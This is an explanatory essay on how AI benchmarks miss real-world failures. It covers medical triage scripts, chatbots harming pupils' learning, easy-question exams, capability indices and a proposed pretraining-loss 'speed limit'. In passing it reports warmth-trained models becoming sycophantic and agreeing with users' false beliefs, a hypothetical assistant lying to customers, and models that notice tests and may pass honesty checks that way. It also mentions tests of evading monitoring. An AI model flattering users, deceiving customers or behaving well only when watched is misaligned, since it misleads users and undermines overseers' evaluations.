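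Hua and colleagues tried a far cheaper test than a trial with 1,298 people. Doctors wrote four short scripts in which a patient opens with a vague message and reveals the danger later. One patient begins "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" and later reveals that they have diabetes, skipped an insulin dose and are breathing strangely. These details suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The researchers ran each script once on each of three models with no instructions, then again with an instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice.

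| What the model did | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asked at least three questions about urgency in its first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Corrected a dangerous plan once the patient stated it | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Wrote a summary the patient could read to a doctor | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

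Without the instruction, all three models gave the vomiting patient advice suited to food poisoning or dehydration, and none asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply. They did better with a patient who opened with "chest hurt", presumably because chest pain sounds alarming. This failure to ask was worst when the opening message sounded harmless. A test that graded only the final advice would have missed it, because the models nearly always corrected a dangerous plan once they heard of it.

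Four scripts run once each can show that a fault exists but not how common it is. They also cover only the model's side of the conversation. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication in its first reply. The script continues either way, but a real patient may take the first paragraph as the answer and go to bed. Hua and colleagues also ran two of the cases with a language model playing the patient and answering only the questions it was asked. But EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* reports that in Bean's study, neither benchmark scores nor simulated patients predicted how badly people would do. Simulated patients can therefore expose a fault in a model but can't yet show that the public will use it safely.

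Small tests can also produce figures that seem more reliable than they are. *CARE-Bench* cites a finding that ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) traces this figure to 33 failures in 64 trials. All 64 were variants of four written cases covering only two illnesses, severe asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis. The failures are still worrying for patients with those illnesses, but they are weak evidence about emergencies in general.

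### Better practice scores and worse exam results

The patients in Bean's study wanted an answer, but pupils do exercises less for the answers than for what they can do afterwards. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) tested this with pupils at a large high school in Turkey.

Nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. The researchers randomly assigned the classes to three groups, which differed only in what pupils could use for practice. One group had its notes and textbook. Another also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had a guarded tutor, also built on GPT-4, with instructions to give hints and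 never the full solution. Teachers had given the tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. The table shows estimated marks out of 100.

| Help during practice | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Compared with a textbook, the unrestricted chatbot raised practice marks by 48% but lowered exam marks by 17%. The guarded tutor raised practice marks by 127% and made no detectable difference to exam marks. Practice marks don't measure what pupils can do once the help is gone. A school that looked only at practice marks would have picked the better of the two chatbots, but would have wrongly thought that both were a great improvement on a textbook.

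The chatbot's mistakes don't seem to explain the harm, although GPT-4 answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. When its reasoning was wrong, pupils did worse on the practice problem but not on the matching exam problem. If they had studied the faulty reasoning, they should have repeated some of it in the exam. They were apparently copying the answers, and their most common message was "What is the answer?"

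Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in American adults after 10 to 15 minutes. In their first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then three more without it. Those who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for the others. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants with the AI could avoid exclusion by asking it for answers. A second experiment, with 667 people, removed this flaw by testing participants beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant. The AI group also skipped more problems, but in this experiment that difference could have been due to chance.

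The loss was concentrated among the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. People chose how to use the AI, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for hints is harmless, but it fits the Turkish results well.

A cheap test could have caught this effect. The Turkish pupils sat their exam in the same 90-minute session, and Liu and colleagues paid each of the 354 people in their first experiment $2.60, or about $920 in all. A tester could even do without participants by asking a tutoring product "What is the answer?" a few hundred times and counting how often it gives it. That would have taken an afternoon and distinguished the two chatbots in the Turkish study.

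Quick tests may miss the worst of the learning loss, though. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 pupils in a Chinese county for up to 30 months as they took up AI tools of their own choice. After six months of use, homework scores were 18% higher, the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, and monthly exam scores were 20% lower. Scores in the entrance exams for high school and college eventually fell by 24% and 18%, but the full loss took about two years to appear. The pupils chose whether to use AI and reported their own starting dates. A pupil who was losing interest in school might have turned to AI and done badly in exams for the same reason. About 80% of the AI users finished their homework faster than the quickest pupils without AI. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little.

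Some trials of guarded tutors have had better results. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an experiment in which Harvard physics students learned roughly twice as much from a purpose-built AI tutor as from a good class, at least on a test given straight afterwards. Oreopoulos and Low's own trial ran for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils in remedial mathematics sessions used exercises from Khan Academy, an education charity, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coaches pupils without giving them answers. Each year they gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more than pupils in ordinary remedial sessions, about what earlier research suggests the exercises alone would produce.

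Almost all the Tennessee pupils tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they had made a mistake. Just 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khanmigo would pass the "What is the answer?" test and might score highly on a benchmark of its replies to good questions, but neither would show that few pupils ask good questions.

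### Models trained to sound warm

Many developers want their models to sound friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training a model to sound warmer affects its factual accuracy, using five models from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. They then trained the models further on the rewritten replies.

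The warm models made more mistakes than the original models. On plain factual questions, the error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, which is a better guide to the usual effect than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user's message also expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding "I think the answer is London".

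Further training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. These models' error rates rose by 3 points at most, and in some conditions fell by as much as 13. Warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 points to 7.0. Warmth itself therefore seems to be responsible, perhaps because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and the models learned the two habits together.

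The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU's exam questions and GSM8K's word problems, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who reran only these tests would have concluded that the friendly tone had done no harm except in the smallest model, because the tests don't measure how accurately a model answers users who are upset or mistaken.

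Tests of the model alone can detect the failure that Ibrahim and colleagues found, as long as the developer chooses suitable ones and runs them again after changing the model's tone. Three of the four question sets that exposed the problem are popular benchmarks (MedQA, TruthfulQA and TriviaQA), and the models got worse on them even when the questions contained no emotion or false belief. The paper's claim that standard tests may fail to detect these risks is therefore only partly right. The testing used 1,625 questions, and adding a sad remark or a wrong guess to each takes very little work.

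A later paper, *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026), disagrees about the harmful requests, reporting that warmth training does make models easier to talk into producing harmful output. It also examines whether the training examples, rather than warmth itself, are at fault. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm has these effects. When they only instructed three models to be warm, without further training, the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent. Large companies may have more careful methods, but many makers of companion apps probably rely on simple training like that in Ibrahim and colleagues' study.

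### The reply that a model benchmark never promised this

Benchmark makers can fairly reply that they never claimed to measure most of this. The patients in Bean's study left out important facts, and the Turkish pupils chose to copy. The Turkish trial supports this reply particularly well because both chatbots ran on GPT-4 and differed only in their instructions, so every benchmark of GPT-4 would have given the harmful product and the harmless one the same score.

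But a score that is the same for both can't be evidence that either is safe to give to a class. Hua and colleagues make a similar point about medicine. Anyone who cites scores from neatly written cases to justify offering a model to patients is also making a claim about what happens when a patient types a few vague words. That claim needs evidence from the product as patients will use it. Bad behaviour by users isn't much of an excuse either, because asking for the answer is the most predictable thing a pupil with a chatbot can do.

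The reply fits the other two cases less well. Ibrahim and colleagues found the errors without involving users, and those errors came from a change to the model. OpenAI's update also changed the model, and the company did test it on users in the real product. It asked whether they liked the new version, and they said they did.

Asking the Turkish pupils how they had done would not have revealed the effect on their learning either. Those who had practised with the unrestricted chatbot did worse in the exam but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Those who had practised with the guarded tutor thought they had done significantly better than they would have without it, although they had not.

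## Uneven abilities and what a single score hides

Exams for people seldom test abilities that nearly every candidate has. A bar exam doesn't need to check whether a future lawyer can count the chairs in a photograph, because anyone who has got that far can. An AI system that passes the same exam may be unable to count them, and a reader can't tell this from its exam results alone, or from an average of many such results.

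### What exams for people leave out

Examiners mostly want to tell candidates apart. If a share $p$ of candidates get a one-point question right, the variance of their marks on it is $p(1-p)$. That is 0.25 when half succeed but only about 0.01 when 99% do, so a very easy question takes up time and barely affects the ranking. Examiners drop such questions, so AI benchmarks that reuse exam papers lack them too.

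*AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) uses the bar exam to explain why a pass predicts competence in people but not in AI systems. A person who has learned enough law to pass can almost certainly also read a client's letter and notice that a page is missing. A model may have learned the law from text without acquiring those skills.

For The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026), a reporter gave several AI products 74 English reading and mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. Claude Opus 5.5 got all of them right. The free version of Perplexity, an AI search engine, got 71 right. It skipped an English question with a chart and a mathematics question with a graph because it could not reliably read the images, and it got a question about a triangle inside a prism wrong. The examiners wrote the chart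 question to test English and assumed that candidates could see the chart. The products ran with different settings and tools, so the results don't reliably show which is best.

Difficulty also works differently for models than for people. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) describes a set of French trivia questions graded as beginner, confirmed or expert. Models' average accuracy fell from 60% on beginner questions to 48% on expert ones, but on the models' weakest topics, it stayed close to random guessing at every level. The researchers also gave questions on the models' six best and six worst topics to five French speakers, whose results declined gradually from beginner to expert. The researchers suggest that difficulty for a model may depend on how much its training data contains about a topic. Five people are a small comparison group, but the result is a good reason not to assume that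 a model that can answer hard questions can also answer easy ones.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark made entirely of easy questions. They began with AI mistakes that people had shared widely on social media. From a pilot set of 500 questions, they identified 23 narrow skills, such as simple arithmetic and following an instruction not to do something. They then wrote new questions for each skill.

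To be included, a question had to be one that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that it was simple to explain, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a leading model's failure would look absurd. One question in the final set shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

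The exam has 544 questions covering 20 skills. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations. Of the 18 models tested, the five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

They also calculated a much stricter score, which gives credit for a family only if the model answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts. On this score the same five models averaged 85.8%. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models reached 18.6%. All five leading models solved every family at least once, so they had the necessary abilities but did not use them reliably.

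The two scores together show that the leading models' errors are concentrated in a minority of families. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, its chance of getting 16 answers in a row right is 0.97 to the sixteenth power, or about 61%. The leading models did much better than that. Concentrated errors are fairly good news for a buyer, because a weakness that keeps appearing in the same kind of task is easier to find and avoid than one that could appear anywhere.

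About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. Mistakes about positions, directions or paths made up 31% of the errors, and miscounted objects another 23% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Longer reasoning helped far less with images than with text, perhaps because a model that has misread a picture then reasons from the wrong facts.

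The exam doesn't show that leading models are worse than people at easy tasks. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores. There is no human figure to compare with the strict score of 85.8%. A person with 90.8% accuracy whose errors were random would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. People's errors probably cluster too, so the true figure would be higher, but comparing the models' strict score with an assumed human score of 100% isn't justified.

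The exam also cannot show how common such failures are in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had failed in May or June 2026. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that models have made significant progress on the questions over the past six months and invites the public to submit new ones that models still get wrong. As long as people keep adding such questions, the exam will always include some that models have failed.

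The exam's main contribution is to show differences between models that ordinary accuracy hides. The five leading models were within about two percentage points of each other on a single try but 12 points apart on the strict score. If the phone company's assistant reads amounts from photographs of customers' bills with no human check, the company needs the strict score.

### Turning many scores into one

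Many people compare models using a single number that combines dozens of benchmarks. One of the best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the index's method, which deals with two problems. Models soon reach the top of each benchmark, after which their scores are too close to distinguish them. Developers also test different models on different benchmarks, so a simple average would favour developers who picked the easiest ones.

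The method gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, both on the same scale:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. When they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the prediction between 0% and 100%. The slope $\alpha_b$ controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. It is low for a benchmark whose questions range from very easy to very hard, and high for one whose questions are similarly hard.

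Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so they fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The public index uses larger numbers for the same kind of estimate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a confidence interval of 152 to 158.

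Two very different systems can have the same capability. Suppose two benchmarks, one for programming and one for reading images, each have a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2.

| | Programming | Reading images | Score predicted for each | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 60% | 75% | 2.55 |
| System B | 60% | 90% | 75% | 2.55 |

Because the two benchmarks have the same difficulty and slope, the method has to predict the same score on both, and the best single prediction is the average, 75%. Solving $\sigma(2(C-2)) = 0.75$ gives both systems a capability of 2.55 on the index, even though A misreads four images in ten and B misreads one in ten. The phone company should buy B because it works with photographed bills, while a software company should buy A.

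The choice of benchmarks can also decide which system ranks higher. Suppose the owner of the programming benchmark splits it into two halves of equal difficulty and publishes them separately, so that programming counts twice. With the difficulties and slopes held fixed, A's average rises to 80% and its capability to 2.69, while B's average falls to 70% and its capability to 2.42. A now leads by 0.27, which is about as much as the best models improved in six months, on Ho and colleagues' estimate of 0.55 units a year. They acknowledge this weakness in their method and say that their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

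Real models differ in the same way as A and B, though less sharply. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models tended to exceed the method's predictions on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, and fall short of them on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. In a related analysis they cite, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that a second number captured much of what the first had missed. He called it "Claudiness", meaning strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

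### How far to trust one number and one ranking

Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't fully describe a model's abilities, but they use one because it predicts a good deal. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their method accounted for 81% of the variation on average. METR's time horizons were not among the 38 benchmarks, but the estimated capabilities accounted for 85% of the variation in them on a logarithmic scale, compared with typically 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data.

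One number works this well because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Ren and colleagues found that scores on some safety benchmarks rise with them too. A combined index is better than any single benchmark for judging whether AI is improving faster than it was two years ago, since few benchmarks stay useful for that long. Epoch AI used one to estimate that the best scores began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to models trained to reason at length.

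In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because they have driven progress despite serious faults. In his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that people should put little trust in a score itself and more in the order in which a benchmark ranks models. His main example is ImageNet. When researchers collected new photographs by the original procedure, every model scored lower than before, but the models kept almost the same order. Scores on the old photographs were therefore a poor guide to accuracy on new ones, but a developer who used them to choose between two models would usually have chosen correctly.

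Rankings of language models are less stable, partly because developers prepare their models for benchmarks to different degrees. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt compare the models to pupils who have had different amounts of exam practice. They propose training every model on the same practice material before testing it. Hardt and others later found that rankings on different benchmarks agree much more closely after this training.

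This is a good way to learn which model has the most potential, which may be what a developer choosing a model to build on wants to know. But the phone company is buying a finished product, and its customers will use an assistant that hasn't had the extra practice. A ranking also can't show whether the top model is good enough. If the best of ten assistants misreads one bill in ten, the company might be better off buying none of them.

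Hardt's case is strongest when all the questions test roughly the same thing, as ImageNet's do. He and Guanhua Zhang have shown that when a benchmark combines very different tasks, its overall ranking becomes more sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter, such as adding a weak model to the comparison. The maker of such a benchmark has to give up some variety or some stability. Neither system A nor system B, for example, is better for every buyer, so a small change in the mix of tasks is enough to put either one first.

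### Profiles of separate abilities

A capability profile reports a system's level on each of many skills without averaging them. The simplest profile is a list of benchmark scores, but such a list is hard to interpret because one benchmark may test several skills and two benchmarks may test the same one. Researchers have tried several ways to identify the abilities that the scores reflect.

Psychologists often use factor analysis to look for a few hidden qualities that would explain why people's results on many tests are correlated. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns (2025) argues that this can go wrong for language models because they differ so much in size. If children aged 5 to 15 took a vocabulary test and ran a race, their results would be strongly correlated because older children do better at both, and a careless analyst might conclude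 that a single talent explains both results. Kearns finds that size affects models' benchmark scores in a similar way, so the "general ability" that factor analysis extracts from them is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

His alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly. In outline, it has two steps:

$$\text{ability} = \text{effect of size} + \text{everything else about the model}$$

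$$\text{score} = \text{weighted mix of abilities} + \text{measurement error}$$

The first step allows one model to be better than another of the same size at, say, logic. The second allows for faulty questions and luck. Computer scientists usually predict scores from size, a method that does not account for either. Kearns fitted the statistical model to results from a public leaderboard of open models. The dominant factor disappeared, and the statistical model predicted scores on new tasks more accurately than the method based on size.

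This weakens the case for a single number, because the strong correlations between benchmarks may mostly reflect developers making models bigger. The number is still useful, just as a child's age predicts their vocabulary quite well. But it is less helpful for choosing between two models of similar size, which is the choice most buyers face. Kearns's method also requires knowing each model's size, which the leading companies seldom publish.

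Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation*, wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand that a question can make, such as attention, logical reasoning or knowledge of a particular field. A language model used the rubrics to rate each question on every scale. The researchers then measured how often a system succeeded as a demand increased, and defined its ability on that scale as the level at which it succeeded half the time.

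Suppose a system solves 90% of questions that demand level 2 in logical reasoning, 50% at level 4 and 10% at level 5. Its ability in logical reasoning is 4, the level at which it solves half the questions. If it solves 50% at level 2 in spatial reasoning, its ability there is 2. The phone company could rate its own tickets on the same scales. If a complaint about where to install a router demands level 3 in spatial reasoning, the system will probably fail, however well it does on average. Zhou and colleagues found that such predictions were more accurate than those of several standard methods, especially for unfamiliar tasks.

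Rating the questions also shows what a benchmark tests. A "reasoning" benchmark whose questions mostly demand specialist knowledge has the fault that Messick called construct-irrelevant variance. But the method depends on rubrics, written by people, that describe what makes a question hard. The French trivia results suggest that different things can be hard for people and for models, so a model might still fail a question rated low on every scale.

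In 2026 Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework based on cognitive psychology. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system with the full range of human mental abilities. The framework lists ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Testers would measure each one separately and compare the system with a representative sample of adults, which would provide the human baseline that the strict score in Humanity's First Exam lacks.

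Google DeepMind found the largest gaps in existing tests for five of the ten faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Metacognition is awareness of one's own thinking, which a model needs in order to know when to say "I don't know". Executive functions include planning and holding back a habitual response. These five faculties are hard to test with a single question and answer. To test learning, for example, a tester has to teach the system something new and test it on that later. Exams for people rarely test these faculties directly either, since a pupil who could not pay attention or plan would not have got through the course.

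A framework that begins with human faculties can still omit abilities that people don't have. For example, psychologists have had no reason to name a faculty for copying oneself onto another computer, because no human can do it.

### A speed limit for AI

The choice between one number and several became a practical question for AI policy in late 2026, when the leading companies began to discuss limits on how fast they develop new models. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

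$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of pieces. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of 0.4 has a loss of 0.92, and the loss falls to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5.

Pachocki points out that this one measure, loss, has remained informative while benchmarks have come and gone. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and 0.91 for GPT-4. It has now fallen below 0.8, and models at that level have transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. He acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

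Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it doesn't measure anything a model learns in the later stage of reinforcement learning. That stage teaches models to write code, solve scientific problems, and be honest and harmless. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report by IT之家, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, which use Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

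| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that stopped developers at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that even GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss.

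Developers could also get around such a limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still think a limit on loss would do some good alongside other measures. Pachocki never proposed relying on loss alone, and Larsen and colleagues note that his post lists advances outside pretraining as a difficulty.

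According to IT之家, Kaplan recommends combining several kinds of evidence rather than adopting a single replacement score: benchmarks of the finished model, including the Epoch index; direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring; and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also place outside auditors inside the companies and have each company wait before using a new frontier model to build its successor. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic had already proposed publishing three measures that are not capability scores: how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

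This combination is clearly better than loss alone. Using the Epoch index puts o3 and GPT-4.5 in the right order, and a direct test of evasion measures an ability that an average could hide. But the index would still give systems A and B the same score, and a limit based on it could let through a model with ordinary overall ability and exceptional ability in a field such as biology. It would also miss the unreliability that Humanity's First Exam found. The proposal is meant to control the pace of development, so it would be unfair to expect it to show whether an assistant flatters its users or leaves pupils less able to work alone. Regulators and buyers who want to know those things need other evidence, which the auditors could help provide only if asked to look for it.

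### What a system can do and what it tends to do

All the profiles described so far record abilities, but two systems with identical abilities can differ greatly in what they tend to do (their propensities). Suppose the phone company's assistant finds the correct refund date whenever a manager asks, but falsely promises an angry customer the money by Friday. It can read the accounts equally well in both cases, so a profile with 18 ability scales would look the same whether or not it lied, and adding more ability scales would not reveal the difference.

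Testers can often distinguish a lack of ability from a bad propensity by giving a system the same task under different conditions. They first give it every reason to do the task well, for example by asking directly for the date and the record it comes from. If it fails, it probably lacks the ability, and better training data or a larger model may help. If it succeeds but gives false dates to angry customers, the problem is its propensities, and making it more capable might only make its false promises more convincing. The method is less reliable when a model has a reason to hide what it can do.

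Some propensities have nothing to do with whether answers are right. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compares the answers 105 language models and a group of people gave when asked for an example of a category, such as a fruit. On average, the most common answer came from 69% of the models but only 36% of people. For a tree, 95% of the model answers were "oak", compared with 31% of people's first answers. "Orange" made up 14% of people's answers for a fruit, but only 3 of 828 answers from the models. Missing knowledge doesn't explain this difference, and all of these answers are correct, so an accuracy score would be perfect. But if a publisher's thousand writers all asked an assistant for ideas, the publisher would get much less variety than the writers would have produced themselves.

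The same ability can also serve opposite purposes. An assistant with excellent social cognition, one of the five faculties that Google DeepMind found poorly tested, can tell that a customer is afraid of losing an argument with the company. It may then explain the refund rules gently, or talk the customer out of a valid claim. A better test of social cognition would help the phone company predict how well the assistant could do either, but not which it would do.

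Anthropic publishes a score for propensities. According to IT之家, the company's automated measure of misaligned behaviour was 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so the larger models appeared to behave better. Kaplan cautions that models have also become more aware of being tested, which makes this trend harder to interpret. A model may pass a test of honesty just by noticing that it is being tested, which wouldn't be enough to pass a hard mathematics exam.

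## Ways to evaluate what benchmarks leave out

Evaluators can assess much of what benchmarks miss by having qualified people judge whole pieces of work, by reading records of what a system did, or by comparing people who use the system with people who don't. These methods all take longer than running a benchmark, and their results need more interpretation.

### Whether anyone would accept the code

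In holistic grading, a qualified person judges whether a whole piece of work is fit for use, including aspects that automatic checks can't detect. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares holistic and automatic grading on 18 programming tasks from two large open-source projects, which took the projects' own developers 1.3 hours each on average. An AI agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks, and a program checked its work using tests that the human developers had written and the agent couldn't see. METR's staff then read some of the attempts and judged whether the project could accept them without substantial extra work.

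The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff read 15 attempts, including four that had passed, and found none that the project could accept without changes.

| Fault | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
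| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Four attempts are too few to give exact rates. Still, the attempts that passed had most of the same faults as those that failed, except in the main function, so METR could learn little about documentation or readability from the test results. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair an attempt that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers took. The agent had therefore produced useful drafts, and a score of 0% would underrate it as much as 38% overrated it. Both projects are also large and mature, with stricter standards than most software.

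METR's own staff had done this grading. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They weren't told who or what had written each one.

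The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although the projects had once accepted all of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

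Maintainers rejected some changes only because they were untidy, and others because they broke other code or failed to fix the problem. They accepted Claude Opus 4's changes only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but far more of Opus 4's failures were just about code quality. Acceptance rates alone would have hidden this progress.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such changes covering 27 tasks, and found one task where a valid solution had failed the tests. OpenAI audited the same benchmark and found many more overly strict tests, but it selected tasks that a strong model kept failing. METR's gap may therefore be slightly too large, though correcting for the one faulty task in 27 barely changed it.

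The models had a single attempt, whereas human developers can usually revise their work after a maintainer comments, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so we can't assume these rates hold for the models of late 2026. Models' code probably still needs checking, since automatic tests can't judge whether it will be easy to maintain.

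### Finished work judged by professionals

Most office work has no automatic tests. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's researchers asked professionals to compare a model's work, such as a financial analysis or a set of slides, with a human's. *GDPval* covers 44 occupations that involve mostly computer work and account for a large share of wages, chosen from nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks based on their own work, along with the files needed to do them. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

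OpenAI published 220 of the tasks. For each one, another professional from the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work is judged at least as good as the human professional's. Graders can consider relevance, structure and appearance, which an answer key doesn't cover.

In the original study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. The company has since developed GDPval v2, an internal test with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*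 (2026). Outsiders can't repeat an internal test, so this gain is harder to assess than the earlier results.

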